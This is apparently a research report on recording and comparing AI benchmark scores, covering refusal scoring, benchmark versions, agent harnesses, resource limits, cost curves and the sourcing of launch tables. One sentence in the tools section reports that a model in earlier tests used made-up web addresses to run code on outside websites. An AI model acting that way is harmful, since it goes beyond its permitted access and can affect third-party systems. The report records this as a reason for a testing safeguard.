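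A task's result can come from two models if a fallback model takes over after the first one refuses partway through. The biology software company LatchBio found that on most of its benchmarks, the majority of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had started its analysis. It had typically written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands before refusing. Only a log of each handover shows how much of the task each model did.

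SpaceXAI labels Fable 5's results well in its model card, with the note "max, with fallback". The table in its launch post, *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), omits the fallback and uses the label "Fable 5 Max".

Safeguards affect scores even when no other model steps in, because a refusal usually counts as a failure. Whether to leave them on depends on the purpose of the test. SpaceXAI turned them off to measure Grok 4.6's capabilities in cybersecurity and biology, reasoning that they would hide the model's full ability, and turned them on to measure how often it refused harmful requests. For CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, SpaceXAI used the results rival models achieved without safeguards where their system cards reported them. Results without safeguards are the right basis for judging danger, but they would mislead a security firm that wanted to know what it could do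 with the product.

A record should also state how refusals were scored. On an internal benchmark of 29 model-development tasks, SpaceXAI left out the tasks that a model refused. GPT-5.6 Sol refused two and scored 52.1% on the other 27. If SpaceXAI had scored those refusals as zero, as Vals AI does in its strict count, the score would have been 48.5%.

The name "Mythos 5.1" may cover at least two or three configurations, so a tester should list which safeguards were active instead of relying on the name. Anthropic's own system card describes the model in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none. It also explains that vetted users could at first get only the life-science restrictions lifted, with the cybersecurity restrictions to be lifted later.

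### Benchmark version and subset

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Grok 4.6 scored 88.4% on Terminal-Bench in August 2026. SpaceXAI's card from the same day lists 26.0%. Both numbers are correct, but the first is for version 2.1 and the second is for version 3.0, which has more tasks and updated software. Without the version numbers, a reader could conclude that Grok 4.6 scored more than twice as high as Claude Opus 5, when it scored well below Opus 5 on version 3.0, the version on which both were tested.

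Version 4.0 followed within weeks. According to Anthropic, it has longer time limits and gives some tasks more memory and processing power. Between 3.0 and 4.0, Opus 5 rose from 43.5% to 52.3%, while Grok 4.6 fell from 26.0% to 20.3%. Different organizations ran some of these tests, so the new version may not account for the whole shift. No fixed number of points would convert one set of scores into the other, so the two sets don't belong on one chart, even though they look similar.

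Composite scores have versions too. Grok 4.6 had 61 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at launch but is now listed at 31, because Artificial Analysis moved to version 5.0 of the index, which has harder tests. Anyone comparing Grok 4.6 with a later model needs the version 5.0 score for both.

Developers sometimes change a benchmark without waiting for its makers to do so. Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the 71 problem statements in CritPt, a physics benchmark, and reported the results as "CritPT-Corrected". The separate name is enough to show readers that they shouldn't compare these results with ordinary CritPt scores. SpaceXAI revised its Grok 4.6 card five days after publication, moving one internal benchmark to harder tasks and correcting results on four others. Citations of that card should therefore include the revision date.

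Readers can't tell from a benchmark's version number whether the tester ran every task. FrontierCode 1.1 comes in a Main and an Extended set, and Fable 5.1 scored 50.9% on one and 63.6% on the other. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks on its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems.

It is possible to work out how much the missing 23 tasks could matter. Let *s* be the reported score, as a share of 477. The model solved 477*s* tasks. On the full set it would have solved at least that many, if it failed all of the missing tasks, and at most 23 more. Dividing by 500 gives the limits:

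0.954*s* ≤ full score ≤ 0.954*s* + 0.046

A reported 70% on 477 tasks, for example, corresponds to anything between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full 500. The full-set score is probably near the middle of that range or close to 70%, since a model is unlikely to fail or solve all 23 omitted tasks. But a predecessor with 67% on all 500 could in principle be slightly ahead. If OpenAI published the list of omitted tasks, anyone with the predecessor's task-by-task results could rescore it on the same 477 and compare the two models directly.

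Anthropic dropped a larger share of ProgramBench, in which a model has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. It excluded 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program failed too many of the hidden tests. This is a sensible reason, and Anthropic scored its three models on the same 166 tasks, so its comparison of Fable 5.1 (87.6%) with Fable 5 (86.3%) is valid. But neither score can be reliably compared with one from all 200 tasks.

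### Prompt, tools and attempts

The best-known case of testing software changing a score concerns LLaMA 65B, a model Meta released in 2023. Batzner and colleagues cite published scores of 63.7% and 48.8% for it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Two programs can word a question differently, and they can also differ in what they count as an answer. One might take the letter the model writes, and another the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. Someone who compared an old model's score from one program with a new model's score from the other could report a gain of about 15 points even if both models were LLaMA 65B.

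This effect is far bigger than the one Epoch AI found with gpt-oss, probably because a modern reasoning model can handle almost any clear wording, while LLaMA 65B had no training as a chat assistant. The safest way to compare models from different years is to rerun the older model with the new software.

A benchmark program may give different models different prompts, so using the same program for both models doesn't ensure a fair comparison. OpenAI's simple-evals library chooses, based on the model, whether to put a system message (a standing instruction) before each question and what it says. Models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 get "You are a helpful assistant." Two older Claude models get a longer message, and reasoning models get none. A comparison of GPT-4.1 with a reasoning model would use different prompts, even though the software and benchmark names were the same. It is best to publish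 the complete text that each model received.

Tools raise scores and can also shrink the difference between generations. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions in dozens of subjects, Anthropic reports the following results:

| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 57.8% | 60.9% | 3.1 points |
| With web access and code execution | 63.8% | 65.0% | 1.2 points |

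Comparing the older model without tools to the newer one with them would produce a gain of 7.2 points. "With tools" is also vague. Anthropic limited the web tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, because in earlier tests a model could use addresses it had made up to run code on outside websites. Anthropic also blocked sites that discuss the exam, used Opus 5 to check the transcripts for copied answers, and marked the confirmed cases wrong. Google DeepMind has also blocked sites that might contain the answers. A tester with a shorter blocklist could get a higher score from the same model.

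The number of attempts causes confusion because testers repeat tasks for two reasons. The first is to reduce noise. Anthropic usually averages five trials, which still gives a pass@1 score. The second is to give the model extra chances. In best-of-*n*, the model produces *n* answers and a selection method, such as a second model, picks the one that counts. In a majority vote, the most common of the *n* answers counts. Pass@*k* needs no selection because one success in *k* attempts is enough, but it assumes that someone can recognize the right answer.

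Suppose an old model has a 40% chance of answering each question correctly and a new one has a 60% chance. Suppose also that attempts are independent and that all wrong answers to a question are the same.

| Rule, with three attempts | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, averaged over the attempts | 40% | 60% |
| Majority vote | 35% | 65% |
| Best-of-3, from random to perfect selection | 40–78% | 60–94% |
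| Pass@3 | 78% | 94% |

The gap between the same two models is 20 points under the first rule, 30 under a majority vote and 16 under pass@3. So even when a tester applies one rule to both models, the size of the improvement depends on the rule. If the tester switches rules between generations, readers can learn almost nothing from comparing the scores.

Developers sometimes mix scoring rules within a document. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3 Deep Think usually reports pass@1, but it uses pass@8 for every model on one physics benchmark. This is fair to the models in the table, but a model that solves a problem one time in five has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in eight tries. A reader who overlooks the exception could therefore badly overrate the model's grasp of physics.

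### Answer extraction and AI judges

Epoch AI compared GPQA-Diamond prompts that specify different answer formats. Two require a last line that begins with "Answer:", and one requires only the letter. A scoring program written for the first format might miss a correct answer in the second, so a new model could lose points only because it formats its answers differently from its predecessor. Publishing the text pattern that the program searches for, with a few of the answers it failed to read, would let others check whether this happened.

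Some requests return no answer. Google DeepMind left out Claude Opus 4.6's results on two science and mathematics olympiads because the model's responses were empty, and GPT-5.2's results on a set of programming contests because the connection kept timing out. In its provider experiment, Epoch AI marked such failures wrong. Leaving out a result prevents readers from comparing the models on that test, while marking failures wrong makes the model's score depend partly on the provider's reliability. Reporting the number of failed requests and the rule for handling them would at least show how much the failures could have affected the results.

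AI judges can differ from test to test, even within one document. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade Humanity's Last Exam and Opus 4.8 for its corrected physics problems. Google DeepMind used Gemini to grade Gemini on the theory papers of the physics and chemistry olympiads. Independent experts confirmed that the model performed at gold-medal level. This is good evidence for the overall claim, but it doesn't confirm the exact percentages.

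The choice of the second model can have a sizable effect, according to Epoch AI. In tau-bench it also affects the task itself, because a second model plays the customer. If the newer model gets a more lenient judge, it will appear to improve, so the record should include the judge's exact version and instructions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's page on its methods, includes the judge's instructions for several benchmarks, along with the patterns used to search for answers, the number of repeats and a version history. Readers can often use this information to see why two scores for the same model differ.

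## Recording the harness and resource limits in agent tests

In a multiple-choice test, the model reads one prompt and gives one answer, but in an agent test it may act a hundred times, and the harness prepares what it reads before every action. Anyone comparing two agent scores needs to know the harness and resource limits used for each.

### What the harness does during a run

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of medical agents, describes a harness as a loop. The harness builds the context, which is everything the model reads before its next action: instructions, tool descriptions and some or all of the history. The model chooses an action. The harness carries it out, adds the result to the history and checks whether to stop. Two harnesses can differ at each of these steps.

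Long runs produce more history than a model can read, so the harness has to shorten it and may cut something the model needs. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 work tasks, such as cleaning sales data. They inspected 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the Nanobot harness. In 38 of them, Nanobot had replaced a tool's output with a notice about shortened history before the model had read the output.

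The tools a harness provides can also affect scores. Yao and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B averaged 65.1 points in the OpenCode harness and 25.9 in Goose. Goose has no tool for reading text files, and Qwen repeatedly tried to call one, while other models used the command line instead. These failed calls affected 33 of the 261 tasks the researchers inspected, so they explain only part of the gap. In other Goose runs, Qwen worked out what to do but never wrote the required files.

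A harness may also resend failed requests, reject malformed output or make the model test its work before submitting it. Such help raises scores but can hide differences between models. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, studied an extreme case in which agents download trade records page by page from an unreliable service. The standard harness handled the retries, paging, removal of duplicates and submission. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 points, while a simple script with no AI model averaged 96.8. The scoring also rewarded tidy reports whether or not the records were right. To reveal the differences between models, the researchers had to both leave the decisions to the models and check the records against the true ones. Eight models then scored between 0 and 0.974 on a scale of 0 to 1.

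An agent that reaches its limit on steps, tokens or time fails the task, even if it was one step away from a correct answer. The harness's instructions can also conflict with the benchmark's. The web benchmark AssistantBench tells agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, but Kapoor and colleagues used a harness that told them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models then explained why they had no answer, and the benchmark counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

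### How much the harness changes scores

The table below shows cases where the model stayed the same and the harness changed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected the first three from public leaderboards. The two on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small subset of SWE-bench Verified, come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Kapoor and colleagues run. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared nine leaderboard entries for Claude Opus 4.6. The last row comes from *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which selected 82 hard tasks from 29 benchmarks.

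| Model | Benchmark | Lower score | Higher score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% (SEAL, a standard harness) | 55.4% (Claude Code) | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34% (HAL Generalist) | 68% (SWE-Agent) | 34 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 12% (HAL Generalist) | 46% (SWE-Agent) | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench | 58.0% (Claude Code) | 79.8% (ForgeCode) | 21.8 |
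| GPT-5.5 | Harbor-Index | 19.5% (Terminus-2) | 28.0% (Codex) | 8.5 |

The largest gap on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard was nearly 48 points, for o4-mini. Epoch AI reports smaller effects on the full SWE-bench Verified, up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

The gaps on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard are so large partly because SWE-Agent is a specialist harness for repairing software, while HAL Generalist has to work on several kinds of task. The specialist harness did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini. On a benchmark about reproducing published research, another specialist harness did better in 9 of 12. However, the generalist harness cost less in 20 of 24 comparisons.

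People are more likely to cite large gaps than small ones, so these cases probably overstate the typical effect. Companies that enter leaderboards also tune their harnesses to win, which may be why Anthropic's own Claude Code came last among the nine entries for Opus 4.6.

### Memory, processors and time limits

Agents install software, compile programs and run tests, so the machine they work on also affects their scores. Anthropic noticed this when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability (*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineering post, 2026).

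The benchmark recommends an amount of memory for each task. Each task runs in a container, which is a sealed environment. A container has two memory settings, the amount the system reserves for it and the amount at which the system shuts it down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended figure, so even a brief spike above it ended the run. The leaderboard's provider tolerated such spikes.

Anthropic then ran the same model, harness and tasks with six levels of resources, from strict enforcement to no limit, and the score rose by 6 points across that range. Tripling the allowance cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between the triple allowance and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points and the score rose by almost 4. Avoided crashes could account for at most 1.6 points of that rise,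 so more than half of it came from runs that would not have crashed. The agents were using the extra memory to solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before.

Resource limits can distort a comparison between generations because models approach tasks differently. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of data-science packages and ran out of memory before writing any code of their own. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed very little memory. A new model that tends to install large packages could look worse than its predecessor on a small machine and better on a large one.

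The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points until testers have documented and matched their configurations. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but Anthropic based it on tests of its own models and hasn't rigorously tested others.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its resource limits using Anthropic's method, which was to run the tasks with ample resources and then choose a level that did not affect the final scores. It also gave every task eight hours. Under its new numbering scheme, any change to an agent's resources changes the first digit of the version number and requires new runs. A change to the grading changes the second digit and requires only regrading existing runs.

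Time limits can matter as much as memory. On the Harbor-Index tasks, the three highest-scoring models ran out of time in 18.7% of attempts and the other six in 36.7%. Slow servers may have caused some of these timeouts. Anthropic has noticed that its pass rates change with the time of day, probably because of traffic, but it has not measured the effect. A useful record therefore includes the reserved and maximum memory, the processors, the time limits, the dates of the runs and the number of attempts that ended in a timeout or a crash.

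### An experiment with three models and three harnesses

Zhang, Xu and colleagues claim that when models of similar ability attempt long tasks, the choice of harness often affects the score more than the choice of model. To test this, they ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs for each pairing of model and harness. Every run was limited to 50 steps and 120 seconds per step.

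The researchers wrote three harnesses. The minimal one passes the whole history to the model and does not retry failed tool calls. The improved one summarizes older steps, offers fewer tools and retries failed calls. The full one adds a self-check after every step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier state.

| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Model variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
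| Minimal | 52.5% | 55.0% | 52.0% | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5% | 63.5% | 60.5% | 4.22 |
| Harness variance | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

The harness variance of a model measures how much its score changes from one harness to another. GLM-5.1 averages 58.17, so its three scores lie 5.67 below, 1.67 below and 7.33 above its average. The squares of these distances are 32.1, 2.8 and 53.8, and their average is 29.56. The model variance of a harness is the same calculation along a row, and measures how much the three models differ in that harness. In symbols, with *B*(*M*, *H*) as the score of model *M* in harness *H*:

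HV(*M*) = variance of *B*(*M*, *H*) over the harnesses

MV(*H*) = variance of *B*(*M*, *H*) over the models

The ratio compares the averages of the two:

average HV = (29.56 + 12.17 + 13.72) / 3 = 18.48

average MV = (1.72 + 1.17 + 4.22) / 3 = 2.37

18.48 / 2.37 = 7.8

The variance ratio of 7.8 overstates the difference because variances are in squared points. The standard deviations are 4.3 points between harnesses and 1.5 points between models, so scores typically varied about 2.8 times as much between harnesses as between models.

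### How far the result holds

The model variance is low partly because Zhang and colleagues chose three models that were almost level on a public coding leaderboard, with scores of 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6. This choice fits their claim, which covers only models of similar ability, but it leaves little difference between models to find. For two models, the variance is the square of half the gap between their scores, so a gap of 8.6 points would match the average harness variance in this experiment. Claude Fable 5.1 gained about 14 points over Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which corresponds to a model variance of 49. The experiment therefore can't show that harnesses matter more than a new model generation does.

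The researchers also built the harnesses to be different, and few people would choose the minimal one for real work. Excluding the minimal harness reduces the ratio from 7.8 to about 3.3. Even the full harness may have lowered the models' scores, since leading models have scored over 80% on the whole benchmark.

Larger studies give lower ratios. Yao and colleagues report scores for ten models in seven widely available harnesses, and the same formulas give a ratio of about 0.55 for those scores. Without the two weakest models, Gemma and Qwen, the ratio is 0.96, meaning that harness and model mattered about equally. They ran each model-harness pairing only once per task, so part of both variances is noise.

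Wang and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from the harness and its interaction with the model, meaning that some harnesses suit some models better. The combined share was about a quarter for five open-weight models in five harnesses. In the experiment with GPT-5.4, Kimi and GLM, it is about 97% of the variation in the table. Shi and colleagues ran eight models on 54 benchmarks and found that the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. Their models included some as small as GPT-5 nano, so a wide range between models was almost certain.

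Zhang and colleagues also report six ranking reversals, cases in which one model beats another in one harness and loses to it in a different one. Six is the maximum possible, even though three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses give nine comparisons. Unless there are ties, at least two of the three harnesses must agree on which of two models is better, so each pair of models can produce at most two reversals. If the models were equally good and each harness ranked them at random, all six reversals would appear 47% of the time.

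Two of the six reversals depend on a difference of one success in 200 attempts between GPT-5.4 (58.5%) and Kimi (59.0%) in the improved harness. The two models tied in the first of the two runs, which contains only three clear reversals. The best-supported reversal is between GLM-5.1 and Kimi. GLM was 2.5 points behind in the improved harness and 5 points ahead in the full one, and the pattern was the same in both runs. But both runs used the same 100 tasks, so the order could change on different tasks.

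The two runs are also surprisingly similar, never differing by more than a point in any of the nine pairings. With only 100 tasks, one would expect more variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run is picked. Someone should repeat the experiment with more runs and tasks before anyone relies on the reversals.

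Moving from the minimal to the full harness raised every model's score by at least 8 points in both runs, so this effect is much less likely to be chance. In the same harness, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 were never more than 2.5 points apart. But a tester who ran GPT-5.4 in the minimal harness and GLM-5.1 in the full one would report 55.0% and 65.5%, and a reader might conclude that GLM was far better.

### The Harness Card

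Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent score come with a Harness Card, a seven-layer form meant to show such mismatches. They filled one in for their full harness.

| Layer | What the tester discloses | Entry for the full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Runtime, sandbox, file and network access, time limits, maximum steps | Docker container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tool | List of tools, their descriptions, error messages | Only relevant tools, short descriptions, structured errors |
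| Context | Size limit, summaries, retrieval of old material, memory | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, retrieval of five earlier steps |
| Scheduling | Order of actions, retries, delegation, stopping rule | Three attempts, return to one of the last three saved states |
| Observability | Logs and saved states | Full logs, ten saved states |
| Verification | Output checks, self-checks, tests | Self-checks, full validation, detection of anomalies |
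| Governance | Permissions, side effects, human approval | List of permitted tools |

Two completed cards show where the harnesses differ, but not how much each difference contributed to the scores. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness into six parts instead of the seven layers used here, with verification and governance combined. Recording all the details matters more than how they are divided.

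The card's full list of fields has no entry for memory, processors or spending, although Anthropic's test found a 6-point effect from machine resources. It also has no field for the harness version, which matters for products such as Claude Code because they change often. Gorinova and colleagues would require testers to submit the harness version, the dataset version and a hash of the environment, a short code that changes if anyone alters the setup. They also want at least one extra run that changes something other than the model.

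Companies may not want to publish the inner workings of a commercial harness. A version number is a reasonable minimum, since it lets others rerun the test while that version is available. Yao and colleagues, for example, list Claude Code 2.1.220 and Codex 0.145.0.

### Choosing between a shared harness, the best harness and a grid

Evaluators usually test models in a shared harness to find out whether the model itself improved. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but the harness may suit one model better than another. On a web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct, so the choice of harness favored one company or the other.

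A simple shared harness can also understate what both models can do. Terminus-2, which Shi and colleagues used as their shared harness, gives agents only a command line, with no built-in tools for images or web pages. On matched tasks, agents ran out of time in 42% of attempts in Terminus-2 and 26% in the other harnesses. GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.8 in both setups, by 3.6 points in Terminus-2 and by 7.3 points when each model used its developer's own harness.

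Testers comparing models' best attainable performance shouldn't assume that a model works best with its developer's own harness. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex came sixth of seven harnesses for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers also need to try as many harnesses for the old model as for the new one.

Yao and colleagues measured how much it helps to give each model its own harness instead of a shared one. They chose the harnesses on one set of tasks and tested them on another. Separate harnesses raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.5 to 2.7 points, but changed average scores, which give credit for partial work, by no more than 0.14 points. Most models therefore lose little on average scores with a good shared harness, but the choice between shared and separate harnesses matters more if only finished work counts.

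Running every model in every harness can answer both questions. Zhang and colleagues recommend using at least two models and two harnesses. For successive generations, that could mean running the old and new models in both the old and new harnesses. If the new model scores higher in both, the gain doesn't depend on either harness. If it scores higher only in the new harness, the developer may still have a better product but should not credit the model alone.

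The objection to a grid is its cost, which depends mostly on the number of tasks. Zhang and colleagues spent $216 on model use for their nine pairings. Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 on 16 pairings across 54 benchmarks, and the grid of three models and four harnesses in *When Agents Fail* (2026) required 35,472 attempts on six benchmarks. A developer with one new model and one old one can reduce the cost by running two harnesses on a sample of the tasks.

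### Spending limits and cost curves

Even when models run in the same harness, the result can depend on the resource limits the tester sets for each one. In the invented example below, the new model starts slowly but makes better use of a high limit.

| Spending limit per task | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 38% | 24% |
| $0.50 | 47% | 41% |
| $1 | 52% | 55% |
| $2 | 54% | 64% |
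| $4 | 55% | 69% |

A tester would report that the new model scores 6 points lower than the old one with a spending limit of 50 cents, but 14 points higher with a limit of $4. Both results are correct, but a reader could not predict either from the other. A plot of score against cost for both models shows that the lines cross between 50 cents and $1, and lets customers look up the result for their own budget.

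Limits on the number of requests to the model have the same effect. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Nanobot earned at least 80% of the available credit on 149 (54%) of the 274 tasks that Yao and colleagues set. It made more than 40 requests in 51 of those successes. A limit of 40 would have cut its success rate to about 36%, unless some of those 51 had already reached the 80% threshold by the 40th request. The other six harnesses never made more than 40 requests on a task with this model, so the limit would not have affected them.

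Testers can draw an approximate curve of success rate against resource limit from a single set of runs with a generous limit, if they log the resources used and the result for each run. For each lower limit, they count only the successes that finished within it. This works less well if the harness shows the model its budget, because the model may work differently when little is left. In that case, testers need separate runs at each limit.

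Reasoning effort also belongs on the curve, since higher effort usually costs more but doesn't always help. Kapoor and colleagues found that raising it left accuracy the same or made it worse in 21 of 36 comparisons. Testing only the highest setting can therefore make a model look more expensive and less capable than it would at a lower setting. The most expensive model run was on the Pareto frontier for only one of their nine benchmarks.

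The curve also depends on what counts as success. For GPT-5.6 Luna, Yao and colleagues found three harnesses on the frontier when they used average scores. When they counted only tasks completed in full, OpenClaw was both the best and the cheapest, so it was the only harness left on the frontier.

Testers should publish token counts as well as dollar amounts, so that readers can recalculate costs when prices change. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release, so an old cost figure for it would make a newer model look like better value than it is. Testers should count new input, stored input and output separately, because providers charge much less for input that they have recently processed and stored, and harnesses differ in how often they reuse such input. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex used about 288,000 tokens per task at a cost of 38 cents, while Claude Code used about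 135,000 at a cost of 35 cents.

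## Tracing the scores in a launch table to their sources

When Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, its table listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 78.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, as Digital Applied (2026) reported. A month later, the trade magazine R&D World (2026) listed 83.4% for the same model on the same version of the benchmark. Google had used only leaderboard results from Terminus 2, the benchmark's default harness, while the higher score came from Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness.

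Developers usually assemble a launch table from several experiments, even though it looks like the result of one. A reader can trace the scores by marking who produced each one. The developer may have run the test itself, received the result from the benchmark's owner, copied it from a rival's announcement or taken it from a public leaderboard. For leaderboard scores, the reader also needs to check who ran the tests, because some leaderboard owners run every test themselves and others accept results from entrants. A comparison between generations is sound if the old and new models' scores came from the same tester and setup, even if the rivals' scores in that row did not.

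### Google's method sheet for Gemini 3.5 Flash

Google DeepMind explains the origin of the scores for 13 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Gemini scores | Rivals' scores | Old and new Gemini | Gemini and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Google, for 3.5 Flash and 3 Flash | Public leaderboard | Sound | Fairly sound |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Google, internal harness | Rivals' reports | Probably sound | Weak |
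| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | Google | Rivals' reports | Probably sound | Weak |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Google | Rivals' reports | Probably sound | Weak |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | Benchmark's authors | Rivals' reports | Probably sound | Weak |
| CharXiv Reasoning (charts) | Google | Google for GPT-5.5, otherwise rivals' reports | Probably sound | Better for GPT-5.5 |
| MMMU-Pro (images) | Google | Google for Claude Opus 4.7, otherwise rivals' reports | Probably sound | Better for Opus 4.7 |
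| MRCR v2 (long texts), 128,000 tokens | Google | Google | Probably sound | Fairly sound |
| MRCR v2, 1 million tokens | Google | None, text too long for them | Probably sound | Impossible |
| MCP Atlas, Finance Agent v2, GDPval-AA, Blueprint-Bench 2, ARC-AGI-2 | Public leaderboards | Same leaderboards | Sound | Sound |

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the clearest of the rows that Google ran itself. Google tested the new model and its predecessor, Gemini 3 Flash, in the Terminus 2 harness. The rivals' leaderboard scores come from the same harness but were not run on Google's machines. Memory and time limits can shift such scores by a few points.

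On SWE-Bench Pro, Google averaged five runs of each Gemini model in an internal version of Antigravity, its coding agent. This is a fair way to compare two Gemini generations if both ran in the same version, which Google does not specify. The comparison with rivals is much weaker. Opus 4.7 led the row with 64.3%, according to Digital Applied, but Anthropic produced that score in its own setup. At best, the row compares each company's model in a setup that company chose, so readers can't tell how much of a gap comes from the models. Outsiders also can't rerun the Gemini tests, because they don't have access to the internal version of Antigravity.

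Readers can check a copied score by finding the original. Google's table lists GPT-5.5 at 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, and R&D World reports the same figure and attributes it to OpenAI's launch materials. Readers also need to check the reasoning effort, because Google used rivals' results at maximum effort where it could find them and the best available results where it couldn't.

Scores for two models from the same developer can come from different sources. For its February sheet on Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google DeepMind itself ran the new model on Humanity's Last Exam but took the score for Gemini 3 Pro from Scale AI's leaderboard. That row is a weaker basis for comparing two Gemini models than the same row in the May sheet.

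### Four DeepSWE scores in one week

Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) noted that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all announced models in the first week of September 2026. The models' scores on DeepSWE v1.1, a set of 113 long programming tasks, were 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Marie's *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (2026) warns that these scores did not come from one controlled experiment, although they look like a leaderboard.

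Anthropic reports the 67.4% as an average of five trials at maximum effort and doesn't name the harness in its entry on the benchmark. The 75.4% appears on Meta's model page, *Muse Spark 1.3*. In the text of *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, Google claims only that the model beats most larger ones on DeepSWE, but Vellum, a software company, reproduces the 73.7% from Google's evaluation table. Marie takes the 74.1% from OpenAI's launch table.

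The company Datacurve runs the public DeepSWE leaderboard and tests every model in a simple harness called mini-swe-agent. According to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), the board listed Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 at 74% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 73% on September 4. Google's 73.7% for Gemini rounds to the same figure. Meta used the same harness to get 75.4% for Muse Spark, but it ran the test itself, and its model was not yet on the board. Because the harness was the same, the scores from Google and Meta are fairly comparable. The 1.7-point gap between them is about two tasks out of 113.

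The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol also differ slightly, at 72.7% in Google's table and 73.0% in Meta's. Both companies used Datacurve's leaderboard for their rivals' scores, so Meta probably copied the rounded 73% and added a zero.

Fable 5.1's low score is harder to explain. It is 6.6 points below the leaderboard's score for Opus 5, although Fable 5.1 beats Opus 5 on most of Anthropic's other tests. Anthropic read the failed attempts and found that the model sometimes did more than the task required, such as checking inputs, and that its code then failed hidden tests written for one particular solution. This is plausible, since unrequested changes also lowered Fable 5.1's score on FrontierCode. But Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 and Datacurve ran Opus 5, so differences in setup may account for some of the gap. Running both models in the same harness would show how much.

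OpenAI's table gives the same 67.4% for Fable 5.1, and Marie also found longer matches. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, both OpenAI and Anthropic list 55.8% for Fable 5.1, 42.0% for Fable 5, 52.3% for Opus 5 and 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The public leaderboard has 44.5% for Fable 5 and 51.8% for Opus 5, so OpenAI almost certainly took its scores for those two models from Anthropic. The 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own older model, comes from a public leaderboard run that used Codex CLI at maximum effort. OpenAI's row therefore compares GPT-5.6 Sol fairly with GPT-6 Astra only if the Astra run used a similar setup.

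### Different scores for Claude Opus 5

The tables from Anthropic and Meta also disagree about models that neither company was launching that week.

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Opus 5, partial credit | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, Opus 5, full completion only | 39.6% | 31.4% |
| AutomationBench, Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |
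| GDPval-AA v2, Opus 5 | 1824 | 1824 |
| GDPval-AA v2, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1711 | 1710 |

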